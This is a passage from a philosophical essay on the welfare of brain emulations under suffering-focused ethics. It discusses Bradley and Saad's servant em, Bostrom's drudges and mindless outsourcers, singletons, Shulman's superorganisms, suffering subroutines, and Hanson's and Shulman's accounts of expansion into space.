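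Bradley and Saad answer that nobody could make an emulation the way the Person-o-Matic makes a servant who loves her work from the first moment. Engineers can't write values directly into a brain, so Emma's makers have to train them in. They start from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers, and at one stage they put her through about ten million years of experience in under two calendar years. When she has an unwelcome thought, they induce stress, anxiety or fear until she stops having it. They also let her believe she has escaped, watch what she does, and then erase her memory of it. After this training, she might say enthusiastically that she is happy to do people's taxes.

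Bradley and Saad count ten kinds of wrong in this history, including brainwashing, deception and the infliction of suffering, and they deny that Emma's later happiness makes up for them. Having supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't justify punching her. A pleasant life for one copy also doesn't compensate for what happened to an earlier copy that the company deleted. Emma's consent doesn't justify the process that produced it either, because the company needed her consent before it began.

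These objections are much weaker against Caplan's ems, because owners would select them rather than design them. Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing willing servants violates their autonomy. But a woman who loved serving before her scan got her values the way the rest of us get ours, and copying her involves no such design.

Other objections apply to her. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, an imaginary conscious spacecraft that joyfully dives into the sun to collect data. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, the philosophers who invented it, argue that if the data were trivial, the probe would lack self-respect and its makers would have done wrong. A brilliant em who lived only to type receipts might be in the same position. A 2022 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine objects on political grounds that the servant of a kind master is still unfree. The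 master could change his mind at any time, so the servant must stay on guard.

On a purely hedonic suffering-focused view, servility and unfreedom matter only if they hurt. If an em feels no distress during an hour of typing, neither a negative utilitarian nor a tranquilist has grounds to object to that hour. Constantly watching for threats usually is distressing, but an owner could choose an em who doesn't do it.

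Such a view does object to Emma's training. Suppose one million of those ten million years were as bad as her later work is good, and a million copies then work contentedly for a hundred years each. The good years outnumber the bad by 100 to 1, so anyone who thinks fewer than 100 good years can outweigh one bad year could accept the training. A strict negative utilitarian or a tranquilist could not accept it, however many contented copies followed. Both would also worry about how the copies are used, since Emma's makers prepare special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

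A right to quit would give ems some protection against a bad owner, and a good owner would lose nothing by granting it as long as his ems were happy. But an em needs time to discover that she wants to quit. Bradley and Saad think Emma should be able to reflect on her values and change them, and an em whose owner reloads her every morning never has long enough to grow tired of serving. On their view, reloading her wrongs her, though on the purely hedonic view it may be a kindness because it keeps her from ever minding that she serves.

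## Bostrom's world of all work and no fun

An em could lose everything except its work even if nobody owned it. If free ems who give up their leisure can outbid those who keep it, the ems without leisure will come to dominate the population. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines a world where this has happened. Its workers are conscious, but they spend their lives in "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", doing drab, repetitive jobs that improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Nobody jokes, dances, plays games or falls in love, because these things no longer help anyone compete.

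Bostrom wrote this paper ten years before *Superintelligence*, where he describes the runner in agony on the treadmill. In the paper, he instead calls the drudges' world "radically impoverished" because of what it lacks, and he doesn't mention how they feel.

Bostrom uses this world and his other dark scenario, an economy with nobody conscious in it, to undermine what he calls the Panglossian view, though he predicts neither. On that view, evolution has produced ever more complex and intelligent life and will therefore keep taking us somewhere good. He replies that past success may have been luck. If life died out on 99.9 per cent of planets before intelligent observers evolved, every observer would still live on a lucky planet and look back on an unbroken record of progress. Even a reliable trend can end when conditions change, as they would if people could copy minds.

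### Why people still play

People today don't behave as though they wanted as many descendants as possible. Bostrom points out that a man who did would donate as much sperm as he could to sperm banks, and that couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support. He calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that our desires evolved under older conditions and haven't adapted to present ones. He expects that if technology and society stayed as they are, our descendants would come to want children for their own sake or to dislike contraception. Culture can produce the same result faster. He cites the Hutterites, a religious sect opposed to birth control, whose women have nine children on average.

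Present prosperity depends partly on this lag. Copying would end it, because an em who wanted as many copies as possible could have them, and such ems might double in number within days. Settling space wouldn't let resources keep up indefinitely. Bostrom notes that even if civilisation expanded in every direction at the speed of light, its resources would grow only as a power of the time elapsed, and a population that keeps doubling eventually outgrows that.

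Prosperity gives people the means to play, but it doesn't explain why they want to. Our Ice Age ancestors did many equally "useless" things with much less to spare. One explanation is that play is a way of showing off. Only a healthy peacock can carry the burden of a large tail, so the tail gives a peahen evidence that a weaker bird couldn't fake. Wit, dancing and lavish parties may similarly show that someone is clever, fit or rich. If ems also needed to show off, some kinds of play might survive.

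Bostrom gives three reasons not to count on this. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, but ems reproduce by copying. Ems might also have more efficient ways to prove their qualities. A bank already trusts account statements more than an expensive watch, and an auditor could inspect an em directly and certify what it can do. Finally, a display can use up a lot of resources without being worth anything in itself, and Bostrom writes that future displays might be like a nightingale's song or more like a toad's croak. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people in the American Northwest, for example, rival chiefs publicly destroyed huge amounts of wealth.

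The point about auditing seems the strongest, since anyone with access to an em's file could test a copy of it. The point about mates applies less well to early ems, who would have human brains and would presumably still flirt. Play also has uses besides display. Hanson expects ems to keep some leisure because it helps them work, and a team whose members enjoy each other's company may well get more done. For Bostrom's scenario to come true, something more efficient would have to replace play in all these uses.

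The blog essay *Technology will destroy human nature* compares this kind of future to a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. He put a virus's RNA, its genetic material, in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to fresh dishes. The strands that copied fastest came to dominate. After 74 generations the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220, losing the parts it didn't need for copying. The essay argues that people could lose much of what makes them human in the same way. But Spiegelman's RNA only had to copy itself, whereas an em must sell its work. An em comedian would need to keep her sense of humour, though she might never have time to enjoy it with friends.

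### Dying out or falling behind

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for conscious beings who still spend some of their resources on things worthwhile in themselves. Drudges could outcompete these agents, taking the resources they live on until the agents die out. Or the eudaemonic agents could survive, perhaps without falling in number, while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards zero.

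A group can fall behind in this way even while growing very fast. Two communities of ems might start with economies of the same size. The drudges' economy doubles every 30 days, while that of the eudaemonic ems, who spend a little on play, doubles every 33. If nothing stopped the growth, after three years the eudaemonic economy would be almost ten billion times its original size but only a tenth the size of the drudges' economy. Its share of the total would have fallen from half to about 9 per cent.

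Bostrom would still call this a disaster. He compares the drudges to a fire that consumes space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. He also doubts that eudaemonic agents could protect their property from such competitors forever. But if they could, someone who cares only about suffering would have no reason to mind the eudaemonic agents' falling share.

### Bored, absorbed or in distress

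In an introduction to suffering-focused ethics, Knutsson and Vinding ask readers to picture empty space. They see no wasted potential in it and don't think adding things could make it better. On their view, using matter to run calm office workers instead of joyful musicians wastes nothing. To judge the drudges' world, they would need to know how the workers feel, which Bostrom leaves out.

Three ems checking the same column of figures could have different experiences. One might be bored and wishing the shift were over, another so absorbed that she loses track of time, and the third exhausted and terrified of making a mistake.

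| | Bored worker | Absorbed worker | Worker in distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarian | Slightly bad, and a waste of hardware that could run a happier life | Good if she enjoys it, but greater joy would be better | Very bad |
| Strict negative utilitarian | Slightly bad | Nothing wrong | Very bad |
| Tranquilist | Bad to the extent that she craves a change | As good as an experience can be | Very bad |

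A classical utilitarian gives happiness and suffering equal weight. Suppose an hour of absorbed work is worth +2 on this view and an hour of play +5. A trillion absorbed workers then produce 2 trillion units of happiness an hour, which makes their world very good, though play would produce 3 trillion more. If an engineer made the work feel like +6, the classical utilitarian would no longer object to the lack of play. Bostrom might still find such a world impoverished, because he writes that much of life's meaning arguably depends on enjoying things like friendship, art and philosophy for their own sake.

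In *Tranquilism*, Gloor (2017) lists boredom and effortful work among the things that bother us in everyday life. On this view, a clerk who is absorbed in work and craves nothing would gain nothing from play, and might be worse off for it. Lovers long for each other, parents worry, and people who play games mind losing, all of which involve craving for things to be different. A tranquilist who looked only at experiences could therefore prefer a world of absorbed workers who never play to the most enjoyable human society in history. So could a strict negative utilitarian, since love also brings grief.

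Many people will see this as a reason to reject both views. Gloor's partial answer is that tranquilism is only a theory of the value of experiences, and a wider morality can also count people's goals. Under that morality, an absorbed clerk who has always wanted to compose music is missing something even if she never thinks about it at work. But competition would favour ems who had never wanted to do anything but work, and they would have what they wanted. The missing music would then matter only to someone who thinks it is bad when good things don't exist.

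Boredom is a minor evil, but there could be a vast amount of it. If a billion bored ems each suffered 1 unit an hour and a thousand ems in torment each suffered 10,000, the boredom would add up to a billion units an hour and the torment to 10 million. A negative utilitarian who wants to minimize total suffering would end the boredom first if both were equally easy to end. Knutsson and Vinding are mainly concerned with severe suffering, not discomfort, so they would presumably help the thousand in torment.

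Bored workers are also inefficient. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, names boredom, tiredness and distraction as reasons people's output varies so much. He thinks starting each task from a file saved at an emulation's best moment might multiply output severalfold, at least on tasks that take less than an hour. So competition strong enough to eliminate play should eliminate much of the boredom too. Whether the remaining workers were absorbed or distressed would depend on which state made them more productive in each job.

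### Taxing drudgery

Bostrom argues that the drudges wouldn't deserve to inherit the world just because they are fitter, since a plague that killed every mammal would also have proved fitter, and its victory wouldn't be a good thing.

Bostrom considers preventing drudges from arising. Software can check that each copy matches its original, so accidental mutations shouldn't be a problem. But ems would still change as they learned, altered themselves and influenced one another, and preventing this might require a static society in which nobody could experiment. Some people alive now would also happily give up leisure to have more copies, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

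Bostrom's alternative is to change which way of life is profitable by taxing the more competitive type and subsidising the eudaemonic type, perhaps through separate tax codes. Without this, suppose an hour of hardware costs $1, a drudge works 24 hours a day, and a eudaemonic em works 18 and plays for 6. Competition among drudges pushes the wage down to $1 an hour, so the eudaemonic em earns $18 a day but owes $24 for hardware.

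Suppose a government taxes each drudge $4 a day and shares the money among the eudaemonic ems. A drudge then needs $28 a day to cover its costs, so drudges stop multiplying when the wage falls to about $1.17 an hour. At that wage a eudaemonic em earns $21 a day and needs another $3. The tax provides this when there are four eudaemonic ems for every three drudges. If the proportion of eudaemonic ems is higher, each one's subsidy shrinks and some can't afford to keep running. If it is lower, the subsidy grows and they can make more copies. Both types therefore survive. Bostrom could accept this outcome, since he thinks that many non-eudaemonic agents would be harmless or useful.

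Eudaemonic ems could instead pay for their own way of life, as people now pay for holidays, but Bostrom doubts that this would be enough. Powerful drudges might rob them, openly or by influencing the law. Over a very long time, eudaemonic ems or their copies might also lose interest in play, and their numbers would dwindle unless as many drudges became eudaemonic.

His remaining worry is that people who want eudaemonic agents to survive would leave others to pay for it. Suppose a million ems each value that survival at $3, and securing it costs $1 million. If each gave $1, each would be $2 better off. But a single dollar pays for only a millionth of the result, which is worth far less than a cent to the giver, so they all keep their money.

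### Why one country could not do it alone

If only one country taxed drudgery, its employers could buy work from abroad at $1 an hour instead of $1.17. The country could ban such imports, but it would still spend on play the resources its rivals invested in growth. In the earlier example, a difference of three days in doubling time left the playful community with a tenth of its neighbour's wealth after three years. Competition between countries would then have the same effect as competition between ems. Bostrom adds that a country that foresaw this might give up play in advance. Shulman expects military pressure as well, since a country with a large enough economic or technological lead could disarm the others.

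Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation. Without outside competitors, it can survive even if it is less productive than it could be. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that hardly anyone notices. It could also be a moral code whose followers favour one another until adopting it is in everyone's interest.

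Bostrom expects that in a general war over resources, eudaemonic agents would fight on more than one side, and some might join the winning alliance on terms that protected them permanently. But that alliance would in effect be a singleton, and he would prefer to create one without a war.

### Rules about who may copy

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss limits on copying. They imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. They argue that societies would probably restrict this, because some people would have enormous numbers of children they couldn't support. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet a child's needs, or governments might issue a fixed number of permits. If such rules would be acceptable for humans who could reproduce this quickly, similar rules may be acceptable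 for digital minds that can.

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that anyone who copies himself might have to share his voting power with the copies. Otherwise someone who does only drudgery could make enough copies of himself to form a majority and abolish the tax on it.

Permits could make the ems who got them much better off. In the worked example where copying stops at 2,500 ems earning $1 an hour, issuing only 625 permits would raise the wage to $2. If all 625 ems then worked only a quarter of the time, labour would become scarcer and the wage would rise to $4, so each could still cover its running costs and have the rest of its time free.

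But the permits wouldn't ensure that anybody used the free time. If ems could sell their permits, drudges would probably offer the most, because they would earn the most from each one. Bostrom and Shulman go further, arguing that society must prevent the creation of digital minds whose treatment or design would keep them from having adequately good lives. Firms and states may not feel a parent's sympathy for the minds they create. Such a rule would need an agreed standard for a good life. An absorbed clerk would easily meet a tranquilist's standard, but might not meet the one in Bostrom's 2004 paper.

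Enforcement would also require monitoring what happens inside every computer capable of running a mind. Bostrom and Shulman accept that this includes privately owned machines. They suggest protecting privacy with a digital inspector that sees everything, reports only whether it found a crime, and then discards its memory of the visit.

### Groups whose members accept deletion

Shulman argues that competition among ems would favour "superorganisms", groups of related ems ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Members would accept deletion at the end of a task, which an em that cared about its own survival might try to escape. They would also accept it after a failed experiment with a new teaching method or a simulated drug. When wages only just cover hardware, even a modest gain in output would let such a group outbid ems who worked for themselves.

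This makes drudgery less inevitable than Bostrom's scenario suggests. A superorganism could limit its numbers to keep its price up, as Hanson suggested for families of copies, and spend the profits on other projects, which might include play but could just as easily include conquest. Shulman imagines a war in which an attacker that struck first would destroy its enemy but lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants. This would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could replace its losses by running new copies on hardware built with the spoils.

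Superorganisms could also make a singleton easier to create. A government could staff its police and civil service with copies of one trusted em and replace each copy after a short time, before its loyalties changed. Rival powers could send joint teams of such copies to check that everyone was keeping to a treaty. Shulman thinks that ems who could form a singleton would probably do so, partly to escape Malthusian competition. But competition might have given them inhuman values by then, so he suggests carefully selecting and cultivating benevolent ems at the start.

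Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He pointed out that organisms and firms often share values on a small scale, but nations do so much less. Copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge again, so a group that kept restarting from one saved em would give up a lot of innovation. He also thought property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains from cooperation more efficiently. An em could agree before being copied that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay its way.

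If Hanson is right, superorganisms are less likely to take over the world, but they are also less likely to provide the coordination that eudaemonic ems need. Property rights and contracts wouldn't help an em whose wages fell short of its costs because it spent six hours a day playing.

### If the singleton goes bad

A singleton could be worse than the competition it replaced. When one country adopts ruinous policies, its neighbours can overtake it, take in its emigrants and show its people a better way to live. Bostrom notes that none of this could happen under a bad singleton, and that surveillance and mind control might let it last for ever. Copies of loyal ems would make such a regime easier to run. Shulman calculates that there could be enough of them for one to watch each of the other residents, and says that they could enforce either a liberal constitution or permanent totalitarianism.

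Bostrom replies that a good singleton could reduce the danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it. It could also limit itself to a few basic laws and otherwise leave people alone. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them. These safeguards depend on the singleton being good enough to keep them. Bostrom ends *The Future of Human Evolution* by cautioning that even if only a singleton could prevent catastrophe, which policies to promote now is a separate question.

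The more weight someone gives to suffering, the more a possible tyranny should worry them. Suppose competition would produce 20 units of happiness and 3 of suffering. A good singleton would produce 100 of happiness and 1 of suffering, while a tyranny would produce 10 of happiness and 50 of suffering. If an attempt to create a good singleton has a 10 per cent chance of ending in tyranny and otherwise succeeds, it produces 91 units of happiness and 5.9 of suffering on average. Anyone who needs fewer than about 24 units of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering should then prefer the attempt, and anyone who needs more should prefer competition.

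If the chance of tyranny were below about 4 per cent, even a strict negative utilitarian should prefer the attempt, because it would involve less suffering on average than competition. This holds only if some of the drudges suffer. If they were all absorbed in their work, such a utilitarian would have no reason to risk a tyranny in order to give them some fun.

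## Bostrom's economy with nobody conscious in it

In the 2004 paper where he imagines the drudges, who work without play, Bostrom also imagines a world with no conscious workers at all. He calls its inhabitants "mindless outsourcers". They start as ems who pay others to do parts of their thinking, and they continue until nobody is left who could be bored or happy.

### Outsourcing a mind

In Bostrom's scenario, as neuroscience improves, engineers learn to isolate abilities in an em's brain as "modules" and connect them to modules from other ems. An em first gives up her own arithmetic because she can rent a module whenever she does her accounts. Next she rents a language module to put her thoughts into words. Finally she hands her personal decisions to an executive module, which reads her goals and manages her money to suit them.

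Each step saves money. Suppose an em costs $1 an hour to run, and 5 cents of that pays for the part of her brain that does arithmetic, which she uses for one minute an hour. Renting a module for that minute costs about a tenth of a cent. An em without her own arithmetic then costs about 95 cents an hour, and copying pushes wages down to that level. An em who keeps her arithmetic loses about 5 cents on every hour she works. Bostrom compares such ems with people who knit their own cardigans as a hobby, but an em on a subsistence wage has no spare money to cover the loss.

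Modules that follow a common standard spread for a similar reason. A language module that works with every arithmetic module has more customers than one that fits only the brain it came from. Eventually the market consists of modules hiring one another, and no complete mind remains, though an executive module might still be managing the savings of an em who no longer exists.

Bostrom allows that this might not happen, because modules may work well together only when engineers tailor each one to the others, and the most efficient bundle may be about the size of a human mind. He sees no strong reason to expect this, since our kind of mind may be the best design only for brains made of neurons. If Hanson is right that brains will stay too hard to redesign during the em era, the outsourcing would come after that era.

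It is hard to say when an em who outsources mental functions would stop being conscious. An em who rents arithmetic is no less conscious than a person with a calculator, but it's much less clear what remains of one who has also handed over language and decisions. Chalmers's argument about gradual replacement doesn't help here, because it applies only if the whole brain keeps functioning as before, and each step of outsourcing takes a function away.

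### Disneyland without children

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes other ways an economy could end up with nobody conscious in it. Ems might modify themselves until they no longer resemble human minds, or engineers might write artificial minds from scratch that are unlike human minds from the start. He considers the danger greatest with AI, because its structure could differ so much from ours. The result could be what he calls a "Disneyland without children", a society far richer and more intricate than any today, with nobody in it to benefit.

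He also suggests that pleasure and pain might disappear even if consciousness doesn't. Humans learn what to do partly from how things feel. An artificial agent could instead use an explicit utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and choose the action with the highest expected number. Suppose a delivery agent scores a punctual parcel at 10 and a late one at 4. The motorway gets parcels there on time nine times in ten, for an expected score of 9.4, and the back road seven times in ten, for 8.2. The agent takes the motorway, and it doesn't have to feel pleasure or pain to make that choice.

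Such an agent might still see colours or follow an argument. Someone who counts only pleasure and pain would value its life at zero, the same as an unconscious machine's, while someone who also values knowledge might not. A tranquilist would ask whether the agent ever craves anything. It could prefer one outcome to another without craving either.

Suffering may not be so easy to remove. In *What If They Need To Suffer?*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2015) suggests that human thinking is efficient because we suffer so much, and asks whether any artificial intelligence worth talking about would have to suffer too. *In defense of artificial suffering*, a paper in Philosophical Studies, argues that suffering may be a necessary feature of superintelligent robots. The delivery agent doesn't refute either view, because choosing between two roads is much simpler than managing a whole life.

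### Would consciousness disappear?

Bostrom doesn't claim that an economy of copied minds would end up with nobody conscious in it. He thinks competition could easily produce minds less and less like ours, and that we don't know whether they would feel anything. Scott Alexander, on his blog Slate Star Codex, thinks many possible futures converge on this uninhabited society. Peter McCluskey doesn't fear it. In *Ems Evolve* (2017), on his blog Bayesian Investor, he complains that people sometimes sound as though they want an excuse to oppose the em economy. The uninhabited society is a weak reason to oppose it, since Bostrom worries more about AI that was never an em.

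In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), Brian Tomasik, an essayist who prioritizes reducing suffering, says intelligent aliens are moderately likely to be conscious, partly because consciousness may have arisen more than once among animals on Earth. He also argues that consciousness seems useful for planning, manipulating mental images and modelling oneself, which any capable planner needs to do. He adds that he may lack the imagination to see how something could be intelligent without being conscious.

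Tomasik raises more doubts in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), in which a sceptic, Alice, argues with a character named Brian. Alice says that sentience helped animals because they were competing, whereas the parts of a single AI all serve one goal. Brian answers that the parts of a human brain may compete too, a hypothesis from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Alice also suggests that exact mathematical methods might one day replace learning by trial and error, so that nothing agent-like would need to run. Brian finds this hard to imagine for messy, specific problems, but again wonders whether this is a failure of his imagination.

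Alice's point about competition is weaker against the mindless outsourcers, because their modules do compete for customers. But Tomasik's own argument is also weaker in their case. The outsourcers would still need planning and self-modelling, but separate modules might do each, and consciousness may arise only when one system does both. Evidence from animals isn't much help, since every animal with a brain uses it to control one body.

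The scenario also depends on a market in modules. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, pointed out that DeepMind didn't need to trade modules with anyone to build AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go. DeepMind mostly started afresh and overtook rivals who had spent years on the details. Tomasik replies in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that Go is simple enough for one system to handle, and that real-world problems are more likely to need outside help, such as a web search. If so, Bostrom's market is plausible, and the loss of consciousness is the more doubtful part of his scenario.

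### How the uninhabited economy ranks

Bostrom thinks this outcome could eliminate almost all value from the future, because the systems that replaced humans would have no welfare. He thinks the change from flesh to silicon makes no fundamental moral difference.

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, use a simple scale that counts a mostly happy life as +1, never existing as 0 and a mostly unhappy life as -1. An economy with nobody conscious in it scores 0 whatever weight you give to suffering. But that weight affects which inhabited worlds score higher, as a comparison of four imaginary worlds shows.

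| World | Happiness | Suffering | Value if both count equally | Value if suffering counts ten times | Value if only suffering counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ems with time to play | 100 | 2 | 98 | 80 | -2 |
| Contented workers | 30 | 10 | 20 | -70 | -10 |
| Nobody conscious | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Miserable workers | 5 | 40 | -35 | -395 | -40 |

With these numbers, the three inhabited worlds stay in the same order throughout, while the uninhabited one rises from third place to second and then to first. A strict negative utilitarian would find nothing bad in it, and so would also prefer it to the present world, where people and animals suffer every day.

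The table leaves out how the economy lost its conscious minds. The last complete mind might disappear only after a long period in which ems could no longer afford to keep their abilities, and some would probably be desperate. A negative utilitarian also has to count any suffering in that period.

Even so, most writers who give priority to suffering don't campaign for this future, just as they don't recommend extinction. Besides the moral objections to emptying the world, there are practical reasons to compromise, which Tomasik gives in writing about people who want to settle space but which apply here too. He expects somebody to develop the technology whatever its opponents do, and he expects those who develop it to end up with most of the power. Suppose outright opposition has a 1 per cent chance of achieving everything suffering reducers want, while a bargain has a 50 per cent chance of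 achieving a fifth of it. The bargain is then worth ten times as much on average.

Tomasik compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of this game, the most successful strategies never betrayed first. Tomasik also worries that suffering reducers could become a despised group, and campaigning for a world without people would quickly make them one. Sotala and Gloor likewise recommend seeking measures that reduce the risk of vast suffering without raising the risk of extinction, because people with very different values can support them.

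Such a campaign might also fail to achieve its own aim. Tomasik argues that even a generally intelligent AI with a goal as pointless as making paperclips would have reason to do science, and might experiment on sentient creatures. An economy with no people in it could run such experiments too, and its modules might themselves suffer.

### One module, a trillion copies

A suffering subroutine is a part of a larger computation that does one job for the rest and may itself suffer. Suppose engineers isolate the part of an anxious em proofreader's brain that reacts when she notices a mistake. They train it to work with standard modules and sell a trillion copies. Each copy compares what some machine did with what it should have done, then sends an error signal that grows with the gap. The machine changes its behaviour to reduce the signal. The copies can't speak, and by this time the proofreader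 and everyone else are gone, so nobody could report or notice any suffering.

One reason to count the module is that, like pain in animals, it marks some outcomes as things to avoid. Another is that it comes from a brain in which noticing a mistake felt bad. In 2014 Tomasik suggested that some robots and other reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards and punishments, might already be marginally sentient.

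The module's failure to report suffering tells us little about whether it suffers. In *What Are Suffering Subroutines*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik discusses the idea that a brain may contain experiences its owner can't report. He borrows a thought experiment in which the citizens of China imitate a brain by talking on telephones. If the pattern of signals is enough to create a mind, the brain they form could be happy and relaxed while all the citizens are tired and miserable, and it would have no way to notice. Tomasik concludes that there could be "silent, voiceless suffering" even in a world whose people were all blissful.

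The module may be too isolated to feel anything, which is a reason not to count it. According to global workspace theory, many unconscious processes in the brain compete for attention, and the brain broadcasts information from the winning process to all its other parts. The theory identifies this broadcast with consciousness. When an anaesthetic stops damage signals from reaching the rest of the brain, the patient doesn't mind being cut. If a module sends its signal to only one machine, that signal could likewise go unfelt.

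But if the signal reached the whole economy, the sufferer might be the economy itself. In the Center on Long-Term Risk dialogue, Brian Tomasik points out that news services and stock exchanges also broadcast selected information to many receivers. Alice asks whether he really means that a stock exchange is conscious, and he says he doesn't know. Bostrom's 2004 paper follows the usual assumption that companies and states have no experience beyond that of their members. If that is wrong, a trillion modules might form one enormous sufferer instead of a trillion small ones.

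The module might also just report errors without minding them. Tomasik compares a similar case to a job application, which doesn't by itself show whether the applicant hopes to get the job. Sending the selection committee cookies would be stronger evidence. He thinks a system has a clearer preference if it changes its strategy after a bad result. The module did that in training, but suppose its owners then froze it, so that now only the machine learns. That makes it seem more likely that the module only reports errors. But if any aversion survived the freezing, the module can do nothing about it, and *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) argues that suffering may arise when a system can't act on its aversion to its current state.

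I think a stronger objection is that nothing in the signal marks it as unpleasant. If the module sends -8 for a serious mistake and 0 for perfect work, an engineer could raise those values to 2 and 10 and adjust the machine so that it behaves exactly as before. Tomasik compares asking whether a simple learning agent feels pleasure or pain to asking whether a waist-high boulder on a beach is a chair or a table. Adding a wooden back would make it more like a chair, while a tablecloth and salt shakers would make it more like a table. The proofreader's dread and her wish for the feeling to stop gave her reaction that kind of context, but the engineers left both behind when they isolated the module.

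### Adding up small doubts

Tomasik's way of dealing with this is to consider every description that might fit a system. He multiplies the moral value of each description by how plausible it is, then adds up the results:

value of the system = Σ (value of description × plausibility of description)

The plausibilities of all the descriptions must add up to 1. Suppose "mild pain" fits our module with a plausibility of one in a thousand and has a value of -1 an hour. "Mild pleasure" fits equally well and has a value of +1, and every other description has no moral value. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally gets a total of zero, however many copies run. Someone who gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness gets -0.009 an hour per module, or -9 billion an hour for a trillion of them. With the same weighting, that is as bad as 90 million ems in serious distress, if each one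 suffers ten units an hour before weighting.

So someone who gives suffering extra weight can object to the modules without believing that they suffer more than they enjoy. Tomasik similarly concludes on the website Reducing Suffering that this kind of uncertainty favours having fewer subroutines and making them less sentient. But if each description has a plausibility of one in a billion, the equivalent number of distressed ems falls from 90 million to 90, and nobody has a good way to choose between these figures.

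Tomasik also doesn't think anyone could discover the right one. He sees "pain" as a concept that people apply to physical systems, as they apply "table", and the plausibility measures how well the concept fits. Someone who thinks there is a hidden fact about whether the module feels anything would instead read the number as a probability, and could hope to find evidence.

Tomasik himself doubts that simple subroutines matter much. He says he feels little concern for present-day software and is "very undecided" about the subroutines of a future civilisation. He also worries that the same reasoning would apply to basic physics. If acting as though you want something is enough to give you a preference, then two electrons that repel each other prefer to be further apart, and particles vastly outnumber any modules we could build. He thinks software's ability to compare alternatives and choose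 the best may make a difference, but he isn't sure it separates software cleanly from physics.

Even the figure of a trillion is doubtful. Programmers often let a compiler, the software that prepares a program to run, paste a subroutine's instructions into the code that uses them. The program does the same work, but it's no longer obvious where one subroutine ends and the next begins. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of a program contain twice as much experience as one, but we would still need to know what counts as a run of our module.

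If the modules do count, the uninhabited economy's score in the last column of the table falls below zero. It may still rank first, because ems' brains also contain parts that detect errors, and the computers that run them contain still more subroutines. Tomasik thinks a utopia of simulated people might contain more suffering subroutines than galaxies full of paperclip factories, because human brains have such sophisticated parts. He suggests that for someone who cares a lot about subroutines, the total amount of computation might matter more than how kindly a civilisation treats its people. The uninhabited economy would then be better only if it didn't use its former people's hardware to run even more modules.

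The design of the modules could also matter. In the dialogue, Brian imagines an AI whose research teams learn either from small pleasures at each discovery, as in Pearce's proposal, or from brief relief from constant discomfort. Both designs might work about equally well, but nobody in Bostrom's economy would be left to care which one the modules used. People would therefore have to build the pleasant design into the common standard before the last complete minds disappeared.

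## Shulman's reply: minds built for happiness could outweigh the workers

In two 2012 blog essays, Carl Shulman argued that a civilisation with resources to spare could build minds whose only purpose is to be happy. If they were happy enough, a small number of them could outweigh a vast population of miserable workers. In one essay, he argued that settlers who want to fill space with happy lives can spread almost as fast as settlers who only want to spread, so they would have resources left over for happiness. In the other, he argued that a mind designed for pleasure could get far more of it from each unit of energy than people do now.

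### Hanson's race for the stars

The essay on settlers responds to a bleaker account, Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Hanson imagines settlers launching craft ("seeds") towards stars and other concentrations of resources ("oases"). A seed that lands safely grows into a colony that launches more seeds, many of which hit dust or break down on the way. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so the first seed to land gets it.

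If a colony has resources R for seeds, each seed takes C to make, and A seeds have to set out for one to arrive, the colony founds R/(C × A) new colonies on average. Hanson shows that this number settles at 1 at the front of the wave. For example, a colony that launches 1,000 seeds, of which one in 100 arrives, founds ten colonies. Another line of settlers could fly faster, at greater risk, until only one seed in 1,000 arrives. That line would found only one colony per generation, but it would reach the next oases first. After enough generations, the settlers at the front are those who have given up everything they could spare for speed.

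Settlers who fall behind keep their ancestors' priorities, so they try to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. He was trying to explain how aliens could have passed through our region and left it looking unused, so in his model a lot of matter and starlight can survive. He doesn't estimate what share the race would destroy.

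In a later chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) describes the frontier settlers' lives as tough and without luxuries, though he thinks they "can still find value, nobility, and happiness". He gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants a million years from now.

### Competing first and spending later

Shulman's *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012) describes two hypothetical neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into many people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and their way of life produces much less happiness, or more misery than happiness.

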